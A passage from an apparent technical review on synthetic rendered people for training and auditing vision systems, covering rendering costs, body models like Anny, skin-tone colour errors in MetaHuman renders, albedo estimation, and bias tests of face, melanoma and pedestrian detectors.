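These are all overall averages, which can hide a serious failure in a small group. If the error for a group making up 5 percent of the test faces rose from 4 to 8, the overall average would rise by only 0.2 points, less than the 0.28-point gap between the synthetic and real results.

Rendering the 100,000 training pictures took 48 hours on 150 graphics processors, or about 4.3 minutes of processor time per picture. At $1 per processor-hour, that comes to $7,200, or about 7 cents per picture, which is close to the cost of the generated faces in SynPain. Rendering also used about 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The $7,200 excludes the scanning and the artists' work, which a team has to pay for before it can render anything. After that, more pictures or new kinds of label add little to the cost. Accuracy on 300W began to level off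 at about 100,000 pictures.

### From faces to whole people

The 2021 simulator covered only the head and neck, and its skin didn't wrinkle when the expression changed. *DAViD* (Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues, 2025) used a later version from Microsoft without either limitation. Its dataset, SynthHuman, has 300,000 pictures divided equally among faces, upper bodies and full bodies. The assets include 3,572 scanned shapes, 548 hairstyles, 50 tops and recorded human movements. Some pictures use complete 3D surroundings instead of panoramas.

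Rendering took 72 hours on 300 machines. If each machine had one processor, each picture again took 4.3 minutes of processor time, although these pictures were smaller than the 2021 ones.

Every picture comes with labels for depth, surface direction and how much of each pixel the person covers. These labels can be exact only after someone defines what they measure. For example, when a person wears glasses, the depth at a pixel could be the distance to the lens or to the eye behind it. Saleh and colleagues could render both, and normally chose the eye. For hair, they replaced the surface directions of individual strands with those of a smoother surface, because the strand directions looked like noise at normal picture size.

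A model with 0.34 billion parameters was trained on SynthHuman and compared with Sapiens, which has 2.16 billion and was trained on 300 million real pictures before its final training on synthetic ones. Averaged over tests on real people, the smaller model's depth error was higher than that of Sapiens on one measure (0.191 against 0.170) and lower on another (0.012 against 0.015). It was consistently worse at estimating surface direction, by an average of 1.1 to 3.3 degrees.

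Saleh and colleagues attribute the errors in surface direction partly to the test labels, which come from 3D captures too coarse to show wrinkles. Blurring the model's output to match these labels improved the scores, but by less than a tenth of a degree in the face and upper-body tests. Coarse labels alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the difference from Sapiens.

The quality of the simulated people mattered. The team trained the same model on SynthHuman and on two sets rendered from 3D scans of whole people, each with about the same number of pictures. One measure of depth error was 0.253 with SynthHuman, compared with 0.495 and 0.278 with the other two sets.

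In the paper, Saleh and colleagues write that accuracy could be lower for some demographic groups and that control over the training data helps them address any unfairness they find. Their main results don't report error by skin tone, age or gender. The depth and surface tests used 3,467 pictures of only ten people, which is too few people for a useful comparison between groups. On the project's website, they add that the models reliably capture a wide range of people and lighting, but they give no figures by group there either.

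Some of the model's failures point to gaps in the asset library. It can mistake a tattoo for a bump or fold in the skin. When an adult's hand holds a baby, the model places the hand much too close to the camera, apparently because the hand looks so large beside the baby's face. Saleh and colleagues expect more varied assets to fix many of these failures.

### Bodies with an age setting

Scanning enough babies and frail older people to fill these gaps would be expensive and raise privacy concerns. Brégier, Fiche and colleagues (2025) avoid scans in *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* by using 1,136 body shapes that artists made for MakeHuman, a free character program. Their model, Anny, has settings from 0 to 1 for characteristics such as age, gender, height, weight and muscle.

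Anny blends the artists' shapes between fixed points. "Child" is at age 1/3 and "young" is at age 2/3, so for an age setting a between them:

shape = (2 − 3a) × child + (3a − 1) × young

At a = 0.5, both weights are one half. The full model does this for several settings at once, producing a continuous range of bodies from infants to elders. The SMPL family, the most widely used body models, instead learns abstract settings from scans, mostly of adults.

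A height setting of 0.7 means nothing until someone relates it to real people. Brégier and colleagues matched Anny's age setting to years, then gave the other main settings distributions that depend on age and gender. They adjusted these distributions until the average and spread of height and body mass index matched World Health Organization (WHO) standards. The resulting bodies fit the WHO's weight-for-height figures better than bodies from a version of SMPL-X extended to children. The standards they cite are for child growth, so the calibration is much better supported for toddlers than for 80-year-olds.

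Brégier and colleagues warn that Anny's settings reflect artists' stereotypes and may not faithfully represent age, gender or ethnicity. The "old" setting, for example, produces an artist's idea of an old body. Even so, the body shapes are reasonably accurate. When fitted to scans of adults, Anny was off by 2.5 millimetres on average, compared with 1.9 for SMPL-X. On three scans of children, Anny was off by 2.0 millimetres and SMPL-X by 3.2, though three scans are too few for a firm conclusion.

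To make training pictures, the team matched Anny bodies to dressed characters from another program, HumGen3D, and placed them in simulated rooms. The resulting dataset, Anny-One, has 780,000 pictures. The team then trained a model to recover a person's 3D body from a picture and tested it on AGORA, a synthetic test set that includes children. The table gives the average error in millimetres for models not trained on AGORA. BEDLAM is an earlier synthetic dataset.

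| Training pictures | Body model | Everyone | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEDLAM | SMPL-X | 140.8 | 186.0 |
| BEDLAM | Anny | 136.7 | 175.6 |
| Anny-One | Anny | 118.5 | 113.9 |

The error for children is a real subgroup error, and it fell sharply. Most of the improvement came from the new pictures, and a smaller part came from the body model. Anny-One also has different rooms and camera angles, so its range of body shapes may not explain all of the improvement. The children's error can look low partly because the same proportional mistake is fewer millimetres on a smaller body.

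There is some evidence from real children too. On CMU-Toddler, which contains real pictures of adults and toddlers, the average error in joint position fell from 153.6 to 102.1 millimetres when Brégier and colleagues used Anny and added Anny-One to the training data. They caution that the children in CMU-Toddler vary little.

### Filling the rare combinations

A simulator's main advantage for balancing data is that it can produce rare combinations as easily as common ones. Suppose 2 percent of web photographs show people with the darkest of six skin classes and 5 percent are dimly lit. If skin class and lighting are unrelated, 10,000 photographs will contain about 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 dimly lit pictures of people with the darkest skin. A simulator can divide 10,000 pictures equally among six skin classes and eight kinds of lighting, which gives about 208 pictures for each of the 48 combinations.Someone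 would have to collect about 208,000 web photographs to get 208 dimly lit pictures of people with the darkest skin.

Testing on 208 pictures is far more informative than testing on ten. If a driver monitor fails on one in ten such pictures, it still has a 35 percent chance of passing a test of ten independent pictures without a failure. With 208 independent pictures, that chance is less than one in a billion.

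But 208 pictures don't necessarily show 208 different people. If only four of a simulator's 200 scanned skins belonged to the darkest class, each would appear in about 52 of the pictures. Suppose the monitor's failures depend on the skin itself and affect one in ten dark skins. A test with four skins would then miss the problem 66 percent of the time, however many pictures the team rendered or lighting environments it used. Scanning more dark skins would lower that rate.

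Each extra attribute also multiplies the number of combinations. Adding three age bands, two genders and five head positions turns 48 combinations into 1,440, leaving about seven pictures for each. In practice, a team has to choose a few attributes to balance exactly and let the others vary at random.

An even grid also changes the average error. If a monitor fails on 20 percent of pictures in the dark-skinned, dimly lit group and 2 percent everywhere else, its average error is about 2.4 percent on the grid but 2.02 percent on pictures in the web's proportions. Readers can't tell from either average that the monitor fails ten times as often on one group as on the others.

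### When the parts don't belong together

Independent sampling means choosing each part without regard to the others, so 50 tops, 50 bottoms and 50 pairs of shoes can make 125,000 outfits. *From Frames to Sequences* (2026) describes a pipeline that samples bodies, tops, bottoms and shoes this way to cover more combinations without anyone having to assemble outfits.

Independence also breaks unwanted associations, such as the link between anger and middle age in the generated portraits described earlier.

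The drawback is that some of the people are implausible. Wood and colleagues sometimes got feminine faces with beards, which they call unusual but not impossible. Their simulator also samples face shape and skin separately, so it could put an old person's wrinkles on a young person's features. If 10 percent of simulated people are children and 20 percent of all hair is grey, independent sampling puts about 200 grey-haired children in a set of 10,000 pictures, nearly as many as the 208 dimly lit pictures of people with the darkest skin.

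In a training set, odd combinations waste some pictures and hide patterns that a model could legitimately use. The good results on 300W suggest that a model can tolerate these combinations, although none of the ablations above removed them to measure their effect. They cause more trouble in a test set, where errors on people a system will never encounter may lower its score.

The remedy is to make some settings depend on others, as Anny does when it sets height and weight based on age and gender. Deciding which dependencies to keep is difficult. Linking height to age removes only impossible bodies, such as a two-year-old who is 1.8 metres tall. But linking hair length to gender would exclude some real drivers, such as men with long hair, and bring back the kind of stereotype the team wanted to avoid.

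Automatic checks can also skew the mix of body types. Brégier and colleagues discard any body whose parts pass through each other, such as an arm that sinks into the stomach. Larger bodies probably fail this check in more poses, so a dataset that began with the right range of weights could end up with too few heavy people. A team can correct for this by counting body types after the check and rendering more of those that are underrepresented.

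## Colour errors in simulated skin

Even if a team gives a sixth of its simulated drivers the darkest available skin, few of the pictures may show skin that dark. The skin setting determines only the colours of a texture. The colours in the finished picture also depend on the lighting, the program's model of skin and how the program converts light into pixel values. In the experiment introduced earlier, Schneider and colleagues compared photographs of real people with renders meant to match their skin.

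Of the 827 people in the photographs, 597 came from the main Chicago Face Database, 88 from a multiracial extension and 142 from a set recruited in Delhi. The photographers did not calibrate the colours, so pixel values don't translate exactly into skin colours.

Schneider and colleagues estimated skin colour from each photograph in four ways. The cheek method averages the colour of two squares on the cheeks. The full-face method sorts the skin pixels into five colour groups and averages the three brightest. The other two apply the same methods to an estimate of albedo from TRUST, a program designed to remove the effect of lighting.

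They then applied each colour to a MetaHuman character, either by multiplying the whole texture by a constant or by adding a constant to it. Suppose the texture averages 200, a freckle has a value of 180 and the target average is 80. Multiplying by 0.4 leaves the freckle 8 below the average, while subtracting 120 keeps it 20 below. The choice of method made no significant difference to the measured colour, which is unsurprising because both aim for the same average.

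The three lighting set-ups were a frontal lamp, Paramount lighting (a portrait style with the lamp high in front of the face) and a recreation of the original photograph's lighting, as estimated by TRUST.

The error is the absolute difference between the ITA of the render and that of the photograph. Its median rose with every step towards darker skin, from 12.12° in class I to 14.45°, 17.35°, 22.62°, 31.15° and finally 49.43° in class VI. In classes I and II it was similar under all three lighting set-ups. In the two darkest classes it depended heavily on the light:

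| Skin class | Matched light | Paramount light | Frontal light |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 4.14° | 31.32° | 39.51° |
| VI (darkest) | 11.37° | 46.61° | 53.85° |

Most renders of people in classes V and VI measured as a lighter class, and few renders of people in class VI measured as class VI. The direction of the error is a little uncertain because, when the four readings of a photograph gave no majority class, Schneider and colleagues used the full-face reading with TRUST, which consistently picked the darkest of the tied classes.

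The published results come from one engine and one character, although Schneider and colleagues say trials with other characters showed the same trends. No human judges looked at the pictures. Menezes, Leal and colleagues also found problems with darker and intermediate tones in MetaHuman characters (*Evaluating Skin Tone Biases in Virtual Human Rendering*, 2025), but the two teams share several members, so this is not an independent replication.

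### Reading the photograph and lighting the face

Colour errors can arise when a program reads the photograph or when it renders the face. For class VI, adding TRUST to improve the reading cut the median error from 56.54° to 42.32° with the cheek method and from 56.93° to 37.34° with the full-face method, reductions of about 14° and 20°. Switching from frontal to matched light reduced the error by about 42°, so the lighting of the render seems to matter more than the reading of the photograph.

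Both comparisons have flaws. Schneider and colleagues used the same four methods to measure the renders, so TRUST may have scored well partly because it evened out the lighting in the pictures it was measuring. And a render under a frontal lamp shouldn't match a photograph taken in other light, because a real person's colour in a picture also changes with the light.

The angle itself exaggerates the gap between classes. Take dark skin with L* = 38 and b* = 12, which has an ITA of −45°, and light skin with L* = 70 and b* = 15, which has an ITA of 53°. Doubling the light multiplies both b* and L* + 16 by the cube root of 2, about 1.26:

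| | ITA before | ITA after | Change in ITA | Colour difference (ΔE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 53° | 66° | 13° | 23 |
| Dark skin | −45° | 8° | 53° | 14 |

A frontal lamp that made faces twice as bright as in the photographs would thus produce errors close to the published ones, even in a renderer that treated all skin alike. ΔE, the colour difference described earlier, would instead change more for light skin (the table leaves out the green-to-red axis). A ΔE that also rose with darker skin would be good evidence of a fault specific to dark skin, but Schneider and colleagues give median ΔE by reading method and by lighting, not by skin class.

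Automatic exposure could produce a similar result. Game engines often brighten dark frames, as cameras do, which would lighten dark faces more than pale ones. Schneider and colleagues left the engine's project settings unchanged and don't say whether automatic exposure was on.

Some of the measured error may therefore be dark skin rendered correctly in brighter light. This would still skew a dataset balanced by ITA, but the remedy would be to change the exposure rather than the simulated skin.

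### Using the whole scene to find the light

Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, designed TRUST to reduce the guesswork, described earlier, in recovering albedo from a photograph. In simplified form,

picture = albedo × light

A pixel with a brightness of 0.06 could show skin that reflects 10 percent of a light of strength 0.6, or skin that reflects 20 percent of a light of strength 0.3. A program given only a cropped face has to choose between these based on its training data. If it was trained on pale faces, it will tend to choose pale skin in dim light.

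The rest of the photograph helps to separate skin colour from lighting. A sunlit street behind the person, for example, is evidence of strong light. In TRUST, one network estimates the strength and colour of the light from the whole picture. A second uses this estimate and the cropped face to estimate the albedo, and a third estimates the light's direction from the crop. Training also penalises the program for assigning different light to faces in the same picture, which pushes it to attribute differences between them to skin.

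Feng and colleagues tested TRUST on FAIR, a benchmark they made by rendering 206 head scans in 50 recorded lighting environments. It contains 2,163 faces with approximately known albedo. *High-Fidelity Facial Albedo Estimation via Texture Quantization* (2024) added results for two later methods, ID2Albedo and its own HiFiAlbedo. The table gives the average ITA error in degrees:

| Method | All classes | Class I | Class V | Class VI |
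|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECA, an earlier method | 28.74 | 9.34 | 39.10 | 84.06 |
| TRUST with the Basel albedo model | 16.19 | 12.44 | 16.67 | 46.37 |
| TRUST with a balanced albedo model | 13.87 | 11.90 | 16.15 | 18.21 |
| ID2Albedo | 12.07 | 18.30 | 19.09 | 10.59 |
| HiFiAlbedo | 21.37 | 31.09 | 20.52 | 25.42 |

DECA and TRUST both estimate skin colour using a model of possible skin colours learned from scans. One such model, the Basel model, came from scans of 200 white people. TRUST also uses information about the scene to estimate the light, but this helps little if the model can't represent the right skin colour. With the Basel model, TRUST's error in class VI was 46.37°. When Feng and colleagues substituted a model learned from 54 scans covering all six classes, the error fell to 18.21°.

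The scene information mostly made the errors more equal across classes. A version of TRUST that estimated light only from face crops had an average error of 14.70° and a standard deviation across classes of 6.60°. The full version had an average error of 14.18° and a standard deviation of 2.63°.

These results help explain why TRUST reduced the errors in the MetaHuman experiment without removing them. Its error on dark skin is still 18° on its own benchmark, and the Chicago portraits each show one person against a plain backdrop, which provides little information about the scene. It also can't correct errors that the renderer introduces later. The newer methods in the table haven't solved the problem either. ID2Albedo is more accurate than TRUST on average, but its accuracy varies more across classes. HiFiAlbedo compares several photographs of the same person and needs no laboratory captures,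 but it does worst on the lightest and darkest skin.

The matched lighting in the MetaHuman experiment also came from TRUST, so the low errors under it should be interpreted with caution. Zeng and Kalantari (2024), in *Analyzing and Improving the Skin Tone Consistency and Bias in Implicit 3D...*, took 100 face photographs from each of four skin-tone groups and estimated the lighting with two older programs. Both programs estimated a distinct kind of lighting for dark-skinned people, and the one Zeng and Kalantari examined more closely generally estimated dimmer light. A face generator trained on such estimates learned to combine dark lighting with skin that was too pale. When they gave the generator the lighting from a dark-skinned person's photograph, it darkened other people's skin too.

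They reduced the problem by dividing out the estimated brightness and adjusting the remaining values so that the lighting statistics for dark-skinned people matched those for everyone else. This assumes that photographers used similar light for both groups.

Zeng and Kalantari did not test TRUST, but any similar error in it would not show under matched light. In the earlier example, an albedo of 0.20 and light of 0.3 give the right pixel for a person whose albedo is 0.10. The skin looks twice as bright as it should only when the team moves the face to another lamp. An error of 11.37° under matched light therefore doesn't show that the simulated skin was right.

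### The case that skin rendering favours pale skin

Theodore Kim, a Yale computer scientist who previously worked at Pixar, blames the research behind the renderers. Kim made the argument in a 2020 *Scientific American* essay, *The Racist Legacy of Computer-Generated Humans*, and developed it with Rushmeier and other colleagues in *Countering Racial Bias in Computer Graphics Research* (2021).

Theodore Kim and colleagues argue that subsurface scattering, the soft glow of light that has entered the skin and come out elsewhere, dominates the look of only young, pale skin. Graphics researchers had worked on this effect for decades and come to treat it as the essence of skin. In dark skin, melanin absorbs much of the light that enters, so surface reflection matters more. If the surface reflects 4 percent of the light, and scattering returns 40 percent from pale skin and 10 percent from dark skin,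 surface reflection makes up 9 percent of the light leaving pale skin and 29 percent of the light leaving dark skin.

Their main evidence is 19 publications they found, including foundational ones, that showed only white people as proof that a method could render "skin" or "human faces". In at least four cases the same bias appeared in commercial software. *The Racial Character of Computer Graphics Research* (Kim, Schor and colleagues, 2026), a later systematic review of the field's leading conference and journal, concludes that researchers formulated supposedly general skin algorithms for translucent, high-albedo material.

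The essay also gives a suggestive example from film, *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001), which came out before the breakthrough in rendering translucent skin. Its fair-skinned heroine looked like plastic, but Kim thought a Black character and an elderly one looked much more realistic.

This is good evidence of what researchers chose to show and study, but it doesn't measure how wrong dark skin looks in a current renderer. Schneider and colleagues say their results support the critique. The link is tempting because Kim had singled out MetaHuman, arguing in a 2021 talk summarised by the animation site Cartoon Brew that its Black characters still had too much subsurface scattering.

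The experiment can't confirm that, because Schneider and colleagues never varied the scattering. Under matched light, the error in class V was only 4.14°. It should have been large if the skin model itself greatly lightened dark skin, unless an error in the estimated light happened to cancel it. The model could still lighten dark skin by a smaller amount, or get the balance of glow and shine wrong, an error that an average colour could easily miss. A direct test would be to render the same dark skin under one lamp with several amounts of scattering and compare the results with calibrated photographs.

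The critique has met resistance. Yale Daily News (2022) reports that a judge forced the rejection of an abstract, but earlier research on variation in skin is a better reply than that rejection. In *Analysis of Human Faces Using a Measurement-Based Skin Reflectance Model*, Weyrich, Matusik and colleagues (2006) measured reflection and scattering in real faces and showed how an artist could use the data to change a face's skin type. Theodore Kim and colleagues acknowledge this as a good-faith attempt, but object that it relied on the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes damage from sunlight rather than appearance. They also list a complete rendering model for Black skin as an open problem. The research therefore did not ignore dark skin entirely, but the critics are still right about its emphasis.

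### Who was scanned

Unless someone edits the colours, a simulator's skins can be no more varied than the scans it was built from. In *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition...*, Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2018) generated training faces from the 2017 version of the Basel Face Model, which is also based on 200 scans. The program draws new faces from a bell curve around the average scan, so rendering more faces hardly widens the range. If the scans had an average L* of 65 and a standard deviation of 4, skin with an L* of 40 would be more than six standard deviations below the average, and fewer than one face in a billion would be that dark. Pushing the older Basel model far beyond its scans doesn't work well either. Feng and colleagues found that one method that did this produced noisy albedo for class V and couldn't reach class VI.

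Microsoft gives more information about the scans behind its face simulator. On the project's website, Wood and colleagues chart the scanned people's self-reported age, gender and ethnicity, and say that the collection covers a range of ages and ethnicities. Self-reported ethnicity is useful for finding groups that are missing altogether, but to find out how many of the simulator's 200 skins are dark, a team would need to measure the ITA of each skin texture from its albedo.

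Scans can also retain light from the lamps used during capture. *Estimation of Spectral Biophysical Skin Properties from Captured RGB Albedo* (2022) describes captured albedo maps that still contained lighting, which the researchers removed by hand. If any remains, the simulator adds the scene's lighting to the lighting already in the skin texture.

Recolouring scans of pale skin is a poor substitute for scanning dark skin. In *Geometry-Aware Texture Generation for 3D Head Modeling with Artist-driven Control*, Fadaeinejad, Dib and colleagues (2025) at the games company Ubisoft used 892 scans to train a program with a melanin setting. They compared it with the usual method of shifting a texture's hue, saturation and brightness. The shift made dark skin reddish and gave some faces greenish lips, which a check of average skin colour would not have caught. Their program's average error in lip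 hue was only moderately lower, at 0.252 against 0.295, but its errors varied about half as much.

### Checking the finished pictures

For the first check, a team can compute the ITA of every albedo texture without rendering anything, compare it with the requested skin class and count how many different scanned people each class contains.

Next, the team can place a virtual grey card beside the face, at the same angle to the lamp, to separate faults in the skin from changes in the light. Using pixel values that are still proportional to light,

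expected skin value = skin albedo × card's measured value / card's known reflectance

If a card that reflects 18 percent of the light gives a value of 0.36, the light has a strength of 2, so skin with an albedo of 0.10 should give about 0.20. If it does, the light and exposure explain the skin's colour. A value of 0.30 suggests that the cause is the skin model or shine on the face.

The team should then measure ITA in the finished pictures for every skin class under every lighting set-up. It should record whether each difference from the expected value is positive or negative, because a simulator that makes dark skin 30° too light has a different problem from one that makes it 30° too dark. Recording lightness and hue separately, as *TrustSkin* (2025) does alongside ITA, helps to show whether the lamp or the pigment has changed.

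ITA should vary with the lamp, so the team needs real people for comparison. It could photograph two people from each class beside a colour chart, under a few lamps that it also simulates. Twelve people are too few to test a driver monitor, but enough to reveal a large colour error. Without such a reference, the result can depend on which program calculates ITA. In *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023), different programs classified different images as dark. Even the images they agreed on did not show moderate brown to black skin, according to an assessment with a dermatologist.

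People should also look at the pictures, since the average colour can be correct even when the skin has a waxy glow or the lips are the wrong colour. Theodore Kim and colleagues recommend involving people who have the kind of skin a program is meant to depict.

If dark skin looks too light under one lamp, the team should find the cause before darkening the texture. Suppose the exposure is twice too high and the team halves the albedo from 0.10 to 0.05 to compensate. The skin will pass the check under that lamp but be half as bright as it should be wherever the exposure is correct.

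## Testing existing systems on simulated people

A team can also use a simulator to test a finished system, even one whose code and training data are secret. For example, the team can render a driver with closed eyes, record whether a driver monitor raises an alarm, then change only the skin colour and run the monitor again. If the alarm sounds for only one picture, the skin colour caused the difference.

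Comparing photographs of different people doesn't show that skin colour causes a system's errors, because the photographs may also differ in lighting. Suppose a driver monitor misses 4 percent of closed eyes in good light and 20 percent in dim light, regardless of skin colour. If half the photographs of dark-skinned drivers and a quarter of the photographs of light-skinned drivers are dim, the monitor would miss 12 percent of closed eyes among dark-skinned drivers and 8 percent among light-skinned drivers, entirely because of the lighting.

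Real collections can have this problem. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that photographs of African-Americans were darker on average than those of Caucasians, and that face-recognition programs made more false matches when both photographs in a pair were too dark or too bright. An auditor can't simply correct for brightness afterwards, because that could also remove part of the effect of skin colour.

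Matched pictures also make a test more precise. Suppose a team renders 200 scenes with both dark and light skin, and the monitor fails on both versions of 18 scenes, only the dark version of 12 and only the light version of two, for a total of 30 failures with dark skin and 20 with light skin. If skin colour had no effect, the 14 scenes where only one version failed should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1 percent of the time. If the same 30 and 20 failures came from photographs of 400 different people, 200 of each skin colour, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time.

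However, the causal claim covers only the simulated drivers. If the simulator renders dark skin too light, as happened with the MetaHuman characters under some lamps, the monitor could pass the test and still fail on real dark skin. A waxy shine that real skin lacks could also cause failures that wouldn't happen with real drivers. The team therefore has to check whether the monitor's performance gap is in the same direction and roughly the same size for real people.

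An audit of representative photographs also measures differences in danger that matched renders can't. If a car fails to detect dark-skinned pedestrians more often because they more often walk on badly lit streets, they face greater danger even though their skin isn't the cause. A test that varies only one attribute helps engineers decide whether to improve detection of dark skin or detection in poor light.

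### When matched faces change the diagnosis

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, applied this reasoning to *Gender Shades*, whose photographs show members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa. Very few of the men have long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men would therefore do worse on dark-skinned women even if it ignored skin colour.

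To separate the two, the researchers used the face generator StyleGAN2. Human annotators rated a large sample of its faces, and a program used the ratings to calculate how to change the generator's input numbers so that mainly one attribute changed. The researchers could then produce a grid of similar faces that varied in, say, hair length and skin tone. Other attributes still changed somewhat, so people rated every face in the grids, and the researchers adjusted for these changes in their analysis.

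Balakrishnan and colleagues then tested two gender classifiers. An audit with photographs found errors related to gender and skin colour. Tests with the generated faces instead found errors related to gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) reached a similar conclusion by recolouring real photographs. Lightening the skin changed the classifier's score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6 percent of the photographs of dark-skinned women. It corrected the classification of only five of 212 such photographs with one recolouring method and nine with another. Because the faces were real, the result doesn't depend on how well a generator draws dark skin.

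Racial gaps in accuracy don't always disappear when the test faces are matched. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) tested three research models on 48,000 pairs of generated faces and found lower accuracy for Black and East Asian faces. But changing a face's apparent race normally alters its features as well as its skin colour, so this result doesn't show the effect of skin colour alone.

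### Searching for failures

The use of a parametric simulator for such tests goes back to *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* (2018), which examined commercial face detection services from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++. The simulated person was a head and torso in a room lit by windows, overhead lamps and spotlights. Skin type could vary continuously from Fitzpatrick I to VI and skin age from smooth to heavily wrinkled. Four more settings turned the head sideways, tilted it, opened the mouth and closed the eyes.

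Trying ten values of each of the six settings would take a million pictures, so the researchers used a search method called Bayesian optimisation:

1. Render a few faces, send them to a service and record 1 for each missed face and 0 for each detected one.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the result for untried settings and estimates its own uncertainty. The model assumes that similar settings give similar results.
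3. Render the face with the greatest expected improvement, which tends to be either close to known failures or in a part of the range that the search has barely covered.
4. Add the result and repeat.

Across the four services combined, the search found 724 failures after 800 samples, compared with 503 for random sampling. The search's advantage was greatest for IBM's service, which missed the fewest faces. The missed faces tended to have darker skin and, to a lesser extent, older skin. The skew was smallest for IBM, which had updated its service after *Gender Shades*.

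The search is good for finding failures but poor for comparing groups. If an early failure happens to involve a dark face turned far to the side, the search will try more faces like it, and skin type will no longer be independent of head position. Random sampling avoids this, but the skin-type difference was not apparent in 1,000 random samples. The head could also turn up to 145 degrees either way. If the random samples were spread evenly over that range, about 38 percent had the head turned more than 90 degrees from the camera, where the face is barely visible and missing it is hardly an error.

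A team can fix this by rendering each failure from the search again with several skin types, keeping everything else the same. If the service misses the face at every skin type, the head position is probably the cause. The team should also re-render faces that the service detected, so that both groups get the same test. It should use several characters, since the 2018 study had only one.

### Darkening real photographs

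A test can also change the light and keep the real people. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, did this for a program that detects people in the dark. They started with raw images, the unprocessed readings of a camera's sensor, in which

pixel value = gain × electrons + black level + readout noise

The number of electrons measures how much light reached the pixel. Light arrives at random, so if a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies by about √N. At 1,000 electrons that is 32, or 3 percent of the signal, and at 10 electrons it is 3.2, or 32 percent. Dividing a bright picture's values by 100 would darken it but leave the noise at 3 percent, far less than in a real night picture. Pais and colleagues reduced the light in a way that also produced the right noise.

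Fewer than 100 people in the real test pictures had an average below 100 electrons, and the detector appeared to do about equally well at every light level. The researchers then took images of 500 well-lit people and darkened each person's image to a series of light levels. With the camera's gain unchanged, mean average precision, an overall accuracy score, fell from 30 percent at 1,000 electrons to 10 percent or less at 10. The detector found nobody below 3.5 electrons.

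To check the simulated dim lighting, researchers paired well-lit people with real people of similar size in dim pictures, then darkened each well-lit person to match the dim one. The detector scored similarly on the real and synthetic dim pictures, except when its boxes had to be very precise.

Researchers measure this precision by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and cover 120 × 200 = 24,000, so the ratio is 67 percent. The detection counts as correct if the test requires 50 percent but not if it requires 75.

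At a required overlap of 80 percent, the real and synthetic scores differed. The detector may have responded to a remaining difference between the pictures, or people may have drawn less accurate boxes on the real dark pictures. The similar scores are encouraging, but they come from three comparisons of 500 pairs and one detector. Overlapping error bars also don't prove that two scores are equal.

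Pais and colleagues did not compare skin tones, but their method suits that purpose. A team could label each person's skin tone in a well-lit photograph, darken the photograph and see whether the detector stops detecting dark-skinned people before light-skinned people. The skin, hair and clothes would be real. Darkening a photograph doesn't move the light source, though, so a midday picture would keep its midday shadows and lack the glare of headlights.

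### Skin lesions made to order

Watanabe, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, used an image generator to test programs that detect melanoma. They trained the generator on about 500,000 pictures from a public archive of skin lesions, then requested 850 pictures of melanoma for every combination of two sexes, eight age groups and six Fitzpatrick skin types, 81,600 in all. Three existing classifiers labelled these pictures and a separate collection of real ones. Since every generated picture was supposed to show melanoma, the test on those pictures measured how many melanomas the classifiers recognised but could not measure how many false alarms they raised.

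Watanabe and colleagues report similar patterns on real and generated pictures. That is true for sex, because each classifier did better on the same sex in both sets. For skin type, the best and worst groups differed:

| Classifier | Real pictures, best and worst type | Generated pictures, best and worst type |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | II (29.8%), I (12.5%) | III (6.4%), IV (3.1%) |
| MelaNet | I (68.8%), V (34.8%) | VI (70.0%), IV (56.8%) |
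| SkinLesionDensenet | III (46.0%), I (31.3%) | VI (52.1%), IV (39.0%) |

They also call MelaNet the fairest of the three by skin type, but it had the widest gap on real pictures, at 34 points. DeepGuide had the narrowest gap on generated pictures, but only because it missed nearly every melanoma.

There may be too few real pictures for a reliable comparison. All three rates for type I are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the collection had only 16 melanomas of that type. A rate based on 16 pictures can easily be off by 12 points or more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the generated test is wrong about skin type, but it gives little reason to trust it.

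The generated pictures also didn't get darker as the requested Fitzpatrick type increased. Watanabe and colleagues point out that the real pictures didn't either, because lighting, camera settings and the lesion itself all affect how dark skin looks. The generator may therefore have reproduced its training data faithfully.

Even so, this is a defect in a test of skin colour. Varied lighting would make individual pictures misleading, but its effect should average out over the 13,600 pictures of each type. If the averages don't get darker, there must be another reason. Cameras may have used longer exposures for darker skin, the Fitzpatrick labels may be only loosely related to colour, or the generator may have partly ignored the request. Watanabe and colleagues show grids of examples rather than averages, so the first step would be to measure the skin around the lesions in every picture and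 compare the average ITA for each type.

MelaNet's detection rate was 13 points lower when the requested skin type was IV than when it was VI, far more than chance would produce with so many pictures. But the request could have changed the lesion's shape or contrast, so the test can't attribute the drop to pigment. A skin simulator such as S-SYNTH avoids this ambiguity by setting pigment directly.

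Age comparisons have a related problem. The generator's pictures of ten-year-olds were the least realistic, scoring 40.6 on a standard measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better. Its pictures of people in their sixties, who were far more common in its training data, were the most realistic, at 25.7. A lower detection rate for children could therefore be caused by less realistic pictures rather than by the classifier.

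### Pedestrian detectors on real streets

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, deliberately avoided generated pictures because they can look unnatural. They tested eight detectors on four sets of real street photographs, labelling 20,115 people by age and using existing skin-tone labels for 3,513. Four of the detectors find many kinds of objects, and four are specialised for pedestrians. The table gives the average share of people they missed in the final results:

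| Detectors | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four general | 9.3% | 34.9% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Four specialised | 38.2% | 52.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
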